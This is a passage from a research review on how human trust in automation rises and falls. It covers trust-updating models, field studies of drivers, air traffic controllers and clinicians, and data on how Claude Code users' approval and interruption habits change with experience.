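The number *b*₁ describes how poorly the display conveys the automation's capability. If it is 1, belief jumps straight to the truth. If it is 10, belief closes a tenth of the gap at each step. When the operator cannot observe the automation, belief drifts back towards its starting value, *B*₀, at a speed that depends on another number, *b*₀:

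*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + (1/*b*₀) × (*B*₀ − *B*(*n* − 1))

The operator's belief about their own ability to run the plant by hand, *M*, follows the same two equations, with manual capability in place of *C*.

Trust, *T*, and self-confidence, *SC*, then follow these beliefs with a delay:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*) + *ε*

*SC*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *SC*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *M*(*n*) + *ε*

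The number *s*, between 0 and 1, sets the inertia. When *s* is close to 0, trust hardly responds to new information, and when it is 1, trust depends only on the latest belief. The term *ε* is a random fluctuation with a mean of zero, drawn separately for trust and self-confidence, that represents everything else that affects them, such as wandering attention.

The operator's preference for automatic control, *P*, is the difference between the two:

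*P*(*n*) = *T*(*n*) − *SC*(*n*)

An operator who is using the automation keeps using it until *P* falls below −*θ*, and one who is working by hand returns to the automation only when *P* rises above *θ*. Gao and Lee found that a threshold *θ* of 0.27 suited their data. With that threshold, an operator whose self-confidence is 0.6 stops using the automation when trust falls below 0.33 and does not return to it until trust exceeds 0.87. Between those values, operators carry on with what they are doing, so two operators with the same trust and self-confidence may differ in whether they use the automation, depending on what happened earlier.

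### How distrust becomes a trap

A hypothetical example shows the threshold's effect when automation is hard to observe. An operator has full trust in the automation (1) and a steady self-confidence of 0.6. The threshold is 0.27, *s* is 0.5, the display is perfect and there are no random fluctuations. The automation then fails completely for two steps. Trust drops to 0.5 and then to 0.25, and the operator switches to manual control. Immediately afterwards, someone repairs the fault.

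If the operator can see the automation's performance without using it, trust rises to 0.63, 0.81 and then 0.91, and the operator switches back after three steps. But if the operator can see its performance only by using it, their latest information is still that it does not work. Trust is still adjusting to that belief, so it keeps falling, to about 0.07, while the repaired automation goes unused.

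The operator returns to using the automation only as belief drifts slowly back towards its starting value. If *b*₀ is 50 and the operator began by believing fully in the automation, this takes about a hundred steps. An operator whose starting belief was below 0.87 would never return, except through a favourable chance fluctuation. The operator in this example responded to everything they saw and did not overreact to the failure, but they stopped getting new information about the automation once they stopped using it.

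Gao and Lee simulated this contrast with a group of operators. Operators used the two kinds of automation in the same pattern until the fault cleared, then returned more readily to the kind they could observe. Gao and Lee suggest this could explain why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's pump experiment, while other experiments found that people went back to automation without delay.

They did not test this part of the model against data, and the experiment they used for the rest could not have tested it. Every trial began in automatic control, so even operators who preferred to work by hand observed the automation again every few minutes. As a result, the value of *b*₀ had almost no effect on the model's fit. Starting each work shift in automatic control might similarly help to counter self-reinforcing distrust.

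### How well the model fits

The data came from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. Some heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise. Faults affected the automatic controls first and then the manual ones, or the reverse, and grew larger over ten trials. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 four-minute trials. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much operators used automatic control, depending on the condition.

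Gao and Lee fitted several of the model's settings to these same data, so the figures show that the model can describe the operators' behaviour, but not that it could have predicted it. They also varied one setting at a time in the condition with the best fit (79%), so readers can see which parts of the model matter.

| Change to the model | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Trust has no inertia (*s* = 1) | 77% |
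| Trust ignores new information (*s* = 0) | 38% |
| No threshold (*θ* = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (*θ* = 0.7) | 4% |

The threshold improves the fit most. Operators usually spent an entire trial in one kind of control, whereas a model without a threshold predicts that they switch back and forth. Inertia, which is central to most accounts of trust, hardly improves the fit. The data therefore support the idea that people stick with what they are doing until they have a strong reason to change, but provide little evidence on whether trust changes slowly or immediately.

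### One rate or two

The trust equation also fits poorly with the most consistent laboratory finding, that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Suppose *s* is 0.5, belief always equals capability, and there are no random fluctuations. Trust then moves halfway toward 0 after a failure or halfway toward 1 after a success. If trust starts at 1 and the automation fails for one step and then works again, trust falls to 0.5, then rises to 0.75 and 0.875. Two successes repair three-quarters of the damage, whereas Manzey and colleagues estimated that operators of the life-support simulator needed about 20 successes to make up for one failure.

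A smaller *s* slows the recovery but also shrinks the fall. If *s* is 0.05, one failure lowers trust only to 0.95. No single value produces both a steep fall and a slow recovery, so a model needs separate rates for losing and gaining trust. With a rate of 0.5 for failures and 0.05 for successes, one failure cuts trust to 0.5. Regaining half the loss then takes 14 successes, and after 20 trust is only 0.82.

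Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted a model of this kind to 51 people who supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants reported whenever their trust rose or fell, and each report changed their recorded trust by five percentage points. The model used different parameter values when the robots were doing better than a benchmark based on their record so far than when they were doing worse.

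About a third of participants lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, while 8%, or roughly four people, did the reverse. Williams and colleagues called the remaining 59% ambivalent, though even in this group poor performance had 2.7 times the weight of good performance. Fitting a separate model to each group, rather than one model to everybody, reduced the largest errors in predicting a later session.

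The groupings are rough. In the equations for the group quick to lose trust, even worse performance slightly raised trust, which makes little psychological sense. But if people differ this much, an average ratio of failure to success describes few of them, and the negative loop may be the stronger one for only some operators of the same system.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built unequal effects in from the start. They represent trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. Roughly, *α* is a tally of good experiences and *β* a tally of bad ones. Each success adds a weight, *wₛ*, to *α*, and each failure adds a different weight, *w_f*, to *β*. The predicted level of trust is the average of the curve:

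trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Suppose a person starts with tallies of 8 for successes and 2 for failures, which gives a trust of 0.80, and that each success adds 1 to its tally while each failure adds 3. If the first event is a failure, trust drops to 0.62. If the person instead sees 90 successes and 10 failures, the tallies reach 98 and 32 and trust is 0.75, and one more failure lowers it only to 0.74. In this model, a single success or failure changes trust less as experience accumulates, which fits the life-support experiment, where a second failure lowered trust by less than the first.

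Trust eventually settles at a level that depends on the automation's reliability, *r*, and on the two weights:

long-run trust = *r* × *wₛ* / (*r* × *wₛ* + (1 − *r*) × *w_f*)

With an aid that is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.75 if a failure counts as much as three successes, but at 0.31 if it counts as much as twenty. The two loops balance each other, and weighting failures more heavily lowers the level at which trust settles.

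To test the model, Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who spent about an hour steering four simulated drones and checking their images for threats. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, they estimated typical values for the model's parameters from the other 38 participants, adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the remaining ratings.

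The typical error of Guo and Yang's model was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a more recent model called Optimo. Because the models use different additional information, Guo and Yang had to limit the other two to the drones' record of successes and failures, so neither was tested with all its usual inputs. For most people, the fitted weight of a failure was larger than that of a success. Guo and Yang's model fit some participants poorly, including four who reported almost no trust throughout, whatever the drones did.

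Under this tally, if the person in the example sees 1,000 successes in a row, the next failure lowers their trust by just 0.003. Such a small drop might be reasonable if the automation never changes, as the model assumes. But it would be a poor response to a failure that signals a worn sensor or a bad software update, because trust would barely fall at the first signs of trouble. Guo and Yang's participants saw only 100 trials, with failures throughout, so the data cannot show whether people really respond so weakly.

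Their model also assumes that people learn about the automation only by observing it directly. *TIP* (2023) extends the tally to teams, where hearing how much a teammate trusts a robot also changes a person's own trust. An operator who has stopped using a robot could still learn from teammates that it is working well, provided that they report their trust honestly.

### Ratings that stay put

In all these models, trust changes a little after every event, but people's ratings often stay the same. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people received AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change.

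People were more likely to change their ratings when the outcome was more surprising, given what they had previously said. Biswas and colleagues compared 18 possible rules for each person's ten ratings on a task, and "no change" best described 36% of the 656 sequences they could classify. A rule with unequal responses to successes and failures came second. However, ten ratings are too few to identify a rule with confidence. When the researchers generated artificial sequences from the unequal-response rule, their method recognised it only 40% of the time.

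An unchanged rating doesn't prove that a person's belief stayed the same, since people may not bother to move a slider from 80 to 81. But the result suggests caution about the small gain in trust that the models assign to each success. Another correct answer hardly surprises a person who already expects the automation to be right. The average rating may rise smoothly because a few people occasionally change their ratings by a lot, while most leave theirs unchanged.

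### Other influences on monitoring and use

Complacency may also be caused by something other than trust. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), Farrell and Lewandowsky modeled how people monitor automation with a connectionist model, a simplified neural network. The model reproduces the decline in monitoring, the difference between constant and varying reliability found in the flight simulation, the effect of task complexity, and the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time. These findings were already well established, so the model offers an explanation of known results more than a prediction of new ones. Gao and Lee object that models of this type concentrate on inputs and outputs and describe little of the mental process that connects them.

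A recent driving model adds two other influences on use. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, track a driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload. "Hybrid" refers to the combination of these gradual changes with an abrupt one, switching the automation on or off. Each of the three follows an equation of the same form. For trust it is:

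*T*(*k* + 1) = *a* × *T*(*k*) + *b* × *d*(*k*) + *c*

Here *k* is the time in seconds, *a* is inertia, *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, *b* is the effect of the construction zone, and *c* produces a steady upward or downward trend. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if either trust or workload is above the driver's threshold for it, or if perceived risk is below the driver's threshold for risk. An overworked driver may therefore use a system that they do not trust.

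Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to each of 16 people in a driving simulator, who could switch the automation on and off as they liked. Trust usually fell in construction zones. Of trust, perceived risk and workload, trust was the slowest to change and perceived risk was typically the fastest. Workload helped explain only one driver's choices, possibly because the drivers had no second task.

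For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. This somewhat overstates how well it predicts, because its prediction never changed for two drivers with a perfect score. They must have kept the same setting throughout, so guessing "no change" would have done as well. The researchers also took seven drivers whom the model had described well, fitted it to the first half of a drive, and predicted the second half. It was right more than 80% of the time for only four of them, and about 40% of the time or less for two others.

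The automation in this experiment never failed, so the data contain no evidence on the negative loop. The model also cannot produce self-reinforcing distrust, because its equations assume that trust changes in the same way whether the car or the driver is steering. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to relax this assumption.

### When successes outweigh failures

Whether trust rises or falls depends on how much each success or failure changes it and how often each occurs. Suppose each apparent success adds 1 unit of trust and each noticed failure removes 20, the ratio suggested by the life-support experiment. Trust then holds steady at one noticed failure for every 20 apparent successes, or about 4.8% of events. It rises if noticed failures are less frequent and falls if they are more frequent.

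Two hypothetical people use an aid that fails in 10% of cases. One notices 82% of its failures and the other 33%, the detection rates of the two groups in the flight simulation. Over 100 cases, the first person notices about 8 failures and loses 72 units of trust overall, while the second notices about 3 and gains 31. Although the aid and the effect of each event are the same for both, the negative loop dominates for the first person and the positive loop for the second.

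How much a person must notice depends on how often the automation fails:

| Failure rate | Share of failures a person must notice for trust to fall |
|---|---|
| 1% | Trust rises even if they notice every failure |
| 5% | More than 95% |
| 10% | More than 48% |
| 20% | More than 24% |

Even a ratio of 20 to 1 would therefore not make the negative loop dominate with automation that fails only once in 100 cases.

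The calculation assumes that every event has the same effect whatever came before it, and that the effects never fade. It counts an unnoticed failure as a success, though counting it as nothing would not change which person gains trust. The ratio and the detection rates come from different experiments with different tasks, and nobody has measured both in the same people. One person gains trust and the other loses it as long as one failure lowers trust by as much as 12 to 29 successes raise it. At the ratio of about 3 to 1 that Yang and colleagues found in their picture-memory task, both people would gain trust.

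Fixed gains and losses also exaggerate the final difference in trust between the two people, because they push trust to the top or bottom of the scale. When Guo and Yang's tally uses the same weights, trust settles at about 0.36 for the person who notices most failures and 0.59 for the one who notices few.

Losing trust can be the worse outcome. The attentive person sees the aid fail in about 8% of cases, close to the true rate, but might still give it up because each failure lowers their trust so much. If they would be right only 80% of the time without the aid, giving it up doubles their errors. The inattentive person keeps a useful aid but thinks it fails a third as often as it does.

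### When checking feeds back into trust

So far each person's chance of noticing a failure has stayed fixed, but in practice it depends on how much they check, and people check more when they trust less. With an aid that fails in 10% of cases, someone who notices 50% of failures slowly loses trust, starts checking more, notices more failures and loses trust faster. Someone who notices 45% gains trust, checks less and notices fewer. Two people who began with nearly the same habits develop increasingly different levels of trust, as in Lee and See's loop, even though both keep using the aid.

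Checking therefore amplifies whichever change is already under way, creating another self-reinforcing loop. Failures reliably restrain growing trust only if they become apparent without anyone checking.

The share of unchecked failures that become apparent on their own can determine whether trust falls. Trust in this aid falls when people notice more than 48% of its failures. If half of all unchecked failures become apparent, trust falls even for people who never check. If only a tenth do, trust falls only for people who check more than about 42% of cases.

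Most of the models leave out how trust affects what people learn about the automation. In Gao and Lee's model, the operator observes the automation equally well however much they trust it, and Guo and Yang assume that people learn the result of every task. Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. Only checking reveals whether the answer was right. Accepting an answer unchecked gives weaker information that makes the AI look better than it is.

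With a poor AI, average trust ended at 0.534 when its errors went unobserved and at 0.497 when people discovered them by checking. The difference is small, and its direction follows from the assumption that unchecked use makes people more optimistic. The simulation is more informative about groups. Increasing the social pressure to copy colleagues who accepted answers unchecked reduced the share of answers that people checked from 29% to almost nothing. In one group under this pressure, making checks easier raised the share only from 4% to 12%, whereas making colleagues' checks visible and strongly influential led everyone to check. Ahana Biswas did not fit any of these numbers to real behaviour.

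Groups that started with high and low trust converged, contrary to what Lee and See's loop would suggest. One likely reason is that the simulated people chose partly at random whether to use the AI. Even those who distrusted it used it occasionally and kept receiving the evidence that Gao and Lee's operator stops receiving after switching to manual control.

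## Field studies of drivers, air traffic controllers and clinicians

The models suggest that successes should outweigh failures over months of use for anyone whose automation seldom fails noticeably. Testing this requires records of people using real systems for weeks or longer. Field researchers can rarely stage failures or ask for a trust rating after every event, so they mostly record behaviour, such as how often drivers pick up their phones or whether doctors act on a warning. In most of the driving studies, attention declined with use, but the driving studies contain almost no evidence on whether failures restored it.

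### A month in a borrowed car

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues studied ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in the middle of its lane. With Pilot Assist on, drivers still had to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

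The researchers later added 19 drivers. Volvo's dealers had updated the software twice in the meantime, so *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed three groups separately. Group A was the original ten drivers, group B drove after the first update, and group C drove after both. Analysts used highway footage to record how much of the time drivers were eating, grooming, using a phone, pressing the car's controls or otherwise busy with their hands and eyes.

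| | Distracted while driving by hand, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1%, 16.8% | 5.7%, 18.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8%, 9.6% | 7.4%, 24.7% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2%, 18.7% | 31.8%, 33.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. By the second half of the month, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled. The positive loop predicts this increase, but the evidence is weak. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks and was distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes in total among ten people. Group A's overall distraction did not increase by a statistically significant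 amount, although its eating and grooming and its driving with both hands off the wheel did.

Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. This could still fit the idea that carelessness grows with experience, because these drivers gained experience much faster. They averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with 16 to 18 minutes each over all four weeks in groups A and B, so they may have gone through the same change in a few days. The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), similarly suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have brought on distraction sooner.

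Other differences could explain group C's behaviour. Its training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limits. The first update kept the automated steering active in more places, such as tunnels and curves, and the second made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers could not separate these influences. The footage dates from 2016 to 2019, so even the 2025 paper describes an early version of the technology.

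### Other reasons for the increase

The study had no control group that drove the same car for a month without automation, so the researchers compared each group's automated driving with its manual driving. In groups A and C, distraction also rose during manual driving. The volunteers may have been more careful at first because they were in a borrowed car full of cameras, and then relaxed. This probably also explains some of the increase with Pilot Assist, although in group A that increase was much larger than the one in manual driving.

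Drivers also chose when to switch the automation on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may wait for an empty stretch of road and then turn on Pilot Assist. As drivers discover this use for it, a larger share of automated driving involves eating, even if they eat in the car no more often than before. Group B's figures fit this explanation, since distraction fell when they drove by hand and rose when they used Pilot Assist.

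Pilot Assist was on for 28% of the recorded highway time in the first two weeks and 16% in the last two. Reagan and colleagues suspect that some drivers tried it cautiously and decided against using it. Average distraction with the system on could then rise without anyone becoming more distracted, because these attentive drivers would count towards the average for the first two weeks but not the last two.

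The study cannot show whether errors by Pilot Assist, such as the automatic steering dropping out, made drivers more attentive afterwards. The closest thing to a recorded failure was the 0.7% of driving time when the system was switched on but temporarily inactive. The researchers excluded this time because there was so little of it and because either the driver or the system could have caused the inactivity.

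McDonnell and colleagues, whose work Reagan and colleagues discuss, measured drivers' mental workload on the same routes before and after six weeks with partial automation. After the six weeks, workload was higher with the automation than without it. Workload with the automation had fallen since the first test only on the simpler of the two highways. Familiarity may therefore lead people to relax on easy roads but not on difficult ones.

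### Learning the timing of a reminder

Automation that seldom fails gives drivers few reasons to pay attention, but carmakers can add one by having the car remind drivers when they are inattentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) examined how 14 people responded to such reminders during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, which controls speed and steering.

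At the time, Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention by detecting slight movements of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it first showed a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 reminders, of which 72 went beyond the first stage.

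From the first week to the fourth, first-stage reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while escalated alerts fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to let the first reminder appear and respond before the sounds began. After an alert, they also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine.

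These drivers learned from the consequences of inattention how long they could ignore the car. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that worked on both the Volvo and Tesla studies, draws this lesson in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). He argues that people trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do just that.

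The reminders were poor signals of inattention. In about half of the first-stage reminders that analysts could code, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The reminders could also draw drivers' eyes from the road to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder but only 56% of the time during it.

Stronger consequences may have had more effect. Four drivers were locked out 16 times, with nine lockouts in the first week and only one in the fourth. But one person accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly reflects how that person learned. Mueller and colleagues also examined behaviour only around the alerts, not over whole trips, so it is unclear whether drivers were less attentive overall.

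Reminders can change what drivers do without reducing their trust in the automation. A driver whose car drifts out of its lane has a reason to doubt the steering, but one who gets a reminder while the car is steering perfectly learns only that they have to nudge the wheel. The effect of reminders on attention depends on how well the sensor measures attention.

### Trust when little goes wrong

The Volvo and Tesla studies tracked behaviour, whereas Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, tracked trust. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Trust followed a power law of learning, rising quickly at first and then by smaller and smaller amounts. It levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of use, and did not decline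 afterwards.

All the drivers had read about the system's limitations in the owner's manual before they started, but they tended to forget the ones they never encountered on the road. Success can therefore also reduce checking without changing a driver's level of trust. The driver might stop watching for a particular hazard because nothing has reminded them that the system can't handle it.

Encountering a limitation can bring that caution back. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on the same project, also describes an experiment in which some drivers knew nothing about the limitations beforehand. After meeting a limitation for the first time, these drivers spent less time on a secondary task whenever a similar situation arose. Their trust also declined because of the unexpected failures. The month-long trials could not observe this negative loop, which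 selectively made drivers more careful where they had reason to be.

People can learn from an automation failure without losing trust in the system. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, drivers understood the system more accurately after it failed, but their trust did not change. Measuring only trust would have missed this effect.

### False alerts in air traffic control

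Alarms provide better field evidence on errors than driving automation does, because alarms make so many errors. Air traffic controllers use a conflict alert, a program that warns them when radar shows two aircraft on course to come too close together. If controllers learn from false alerts to ignore the program, they may respond late to a real conflict, or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

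Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alerts make people slower to respond to true ones or more likely to ignore them. They used radar records of 495 alerts from centres that handle aircraft between airports. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones, and the controllers were no slower to respond. Their conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), adds that aircraft did not fly too close together more often at centres with more false alerts.

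Leaving a false alert unanswered is the right response, so these controllers had apparently learned to tell which alerts mattered. They often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded, which means they were watching the radar themselves. The alert was a backup, and when it was wrong they still had the information they needed.

Other records from American air traffic control show the same pattern. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, and that when they did act, they usually acted before the alert. *Safer Skies*, an account of this research in UXPA Magazine, reports that none of the unanswered alerts led to a violation of the safety rules. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warned that frequent nuisance alerts, which are technically valid but not useful to controllers,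 might make controllers less responsive.

The same researchers estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for traffic between airports were nuisances. The estimates relied partly on how often controllers responded, so the method might have counted useful alerts as nuisances if controllers ignored them. The estimates therefore can't be used to judge whether controllers were right not to respond.

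Wickens and colleagues compared centres and did not follow controllers over time. Even the best centre had a false-alert rate of 28%, so perhaps controllers everywhere had already adjusted to an unreliable system. Rates higher than those in the study could also have a different effect. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. With only two real alerts, even a complete record of responses could hardly show whether controllers had stopped taking alerts seriously.

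### Do experienced operators differ?

The controllers' habit of acting before the alert supports an old objection to laboratory research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Students in the laboratory have little to guide them besides an unfamiliar display, whereas experienced operators know what normally happens next, which situations tend to go wrong and where to look first. Operators may therefore stay effective with less constant attention, and their monitoring may decline less than laboratory results suggest.

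Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accept that experience can reduce the decline in monitoring but argue against relying on experience. They cite a review that found that monitoring worsened within 5 to 15 minutes in several occupations, including air traffic control, health care and the military. Experience helped lifeguards but did not eliminate the decline. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that designers should reduce passive monitoring instead of expecting training or motivation to sustain it.

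This disagreement is only partly relevant to the positive loop. A decline within 15 minutes depends mostly on how long someone has been watching, and a break may reverse it. Learned carelessness depends on how often someone has skipped a check without anything going wrong, so rest should not remove it. Experience could protect operators from the decline but make carelessness worse, because the operators who know best where to look also have the longest history of skipping checks without consequence.

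Wickens and colleagues studied people who were actively directing aircraft, with an alert as backup. A pilot watching an autopilot, or a driver watching Pilot Assist, has less to do while the automation works, so the air traffic results do not show that experience would keep these pilots and drivers attentive.

### Bedside alarms

Hospital alarms are wrong or unimportant far more often than conflict alerts at the centres Wickens and colleagues studied. For *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), Bonafide, Localio and Holmes filmed nurses at a children's hospital, where bedside monitors sounded when readings such as heart rate left a set range. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade magazine, the researchers recorded 551 hours of care by 38 nurses. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 required action, or about one in 235. The median response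 time was 10.4 minutes after adjustment for other factors.

HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded in 1.2 minutes, rather than ten, when the alarm signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. Like the air traffic controllers, they seem to have learned which alarms were likely to matter. This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of useless alarms, but it leaves a child in danger if a serious problem sets off an ordinary-sounding alarm.

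There is also some evidence of a true cry-wolf effect. In *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that nurses responded more slowly when a patient's monitor had produced more unimportant alarms in the previous two hours. In the 2017 study, response times also rose by 15% with every hour of a nurse's shift, which would roughly triple them after eight hours if the increases compound. That rise could reflect tiredness as much as distrust. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to unimportant alarms might matter more than recent exposure, but a study that follows nurses within shifts cannot test this.

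Checking an alarm takes more effort for a nurse than for a controller, which may explain why false alarms seem to do more harm in hospitals. A controller can check a conflict alert by looking at the radar, while a nurse in another room has to leave one patient and walk to another.

### Three years of reminders

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of data from 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City, a much longer record of behaviour than the nurse studies offer. The clinicians' patient-record software produced about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

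In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of reminders and fewer than one in 100 drug warnings. The study tested two explanations for the low acceptance rates: clinicians might be overloaded by the number of alerts, or they might become less responsive to the same alert as it was repeated. Overload fitted the data better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient.

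The typical clinician accepted between 18.6% and 20.9% of reminders in every year of the record, with no decline over time. The researchers also tracked six newly introduced reminders, which 46 clinicians received. If every useless reminder permanently lowered a clinician's trust a little, acceptance of these new reminders should have peaked early and then declined, but it did not.

However, the clinicians may have adjusted before the study began, because the organisation had used the software since 2003, seven years before the study's first data. Clinicians who had already learned to dismiss most reminders might dismiss new ones at the same rate from the first day. The comparison between clinicians also has a weakness, because those who receive more reminders may have sicker patients and less time for each suggestion.

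Other hospital records do show a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts that invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, describes research by Topaz and colleagues at two academic medical centres, where clinicians overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The share they followed fell by about a quarter. But the alerts, patients and staff could all have changed over nine years, so the rise in overrides does not prove that individual doctors lost trust.

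All these figures show how people responded, but not whether they checked the warning or advice first. When a doctor dismisses an allergy warning, the software logs an override whether the doctor clicked it away unread or read it and remembered that the patient has taken the drug safely for years. Logs of accepted AI advice likewise don't show whether the user checked the advice.

### When skill declines instead

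Even a reliable measure of growing dependence on automation would not show that trust had grown, because people who let automation do a task get less practice and may become worse at it. For instance, a doctor who always uses software that highlights suspicious spots during a colonoscopy might gradually lose the habit of searching the whole image. The doctor would then need the software more, even if it had not improved and the doctor trusted it no more than before.

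Skill loss can reinforce itself. Suppose a doctor rates their trust in the software at six out of ten and their confidence in their own judgement at seven. Because their self-confidence exceeds their trust, they work unaided. After a year in which the hospital requires the software, their trust is still six, but their self-confidence has dropped to five. They now use the software even when they have a choice, so they practise still less and become less able to manage without it.

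Declining skill also weakens checking, and records of clicks or glances would not show this. A doctor who has lost skill may look carefully at an image and still be unable to tell that the software is wrong. A software failure might frighten the doctor into looking longer, but this would do little to restore good checking without practice.

Researchers could distinguish inattention from skill loss by taking the automation away. People who had only stopped paying attention should perform well again once they know the automation is off, while people who had lost skill should keep making errors until they have practised. Researchers would need to test people before they start using the system and compare them with colleagues who never use it, since staff and patients also change over time. A month with a borrowed Volvo is probably too short for experienced drivers to lose steering skill, so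 skill loss is an unlikely explanation for what they did with their hands. Skill loss is a much more serious possibility for people who use automation at work for years.

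## Surveys and usage records of AI tools

The Volvo study followed 29 drivers for a month each. Companies that sell AI tools have records of many thousands of users, starting from their first session, so they can compare how beginners and experienced users supervise the same system. Experienced users more often let AI act without asking them first, but it is harder to tell whether they have also stopped watching it.

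### More automatic approval, more interruptions

The most detailed record comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Besides answering questions, it edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent while it worked.

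Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (stretches of work between stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

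As users gained experience, they approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. Anthropic therefore thinks that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who approve each command individually rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Complacency could explain the rise in automatic approval, but it should also make users interrupt less.

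Interruptions are only rough evidence of how closely users watch Claude. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the mix is the same at every level of experience, interruptions for context or corrections rose with experience from about 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely they watch.

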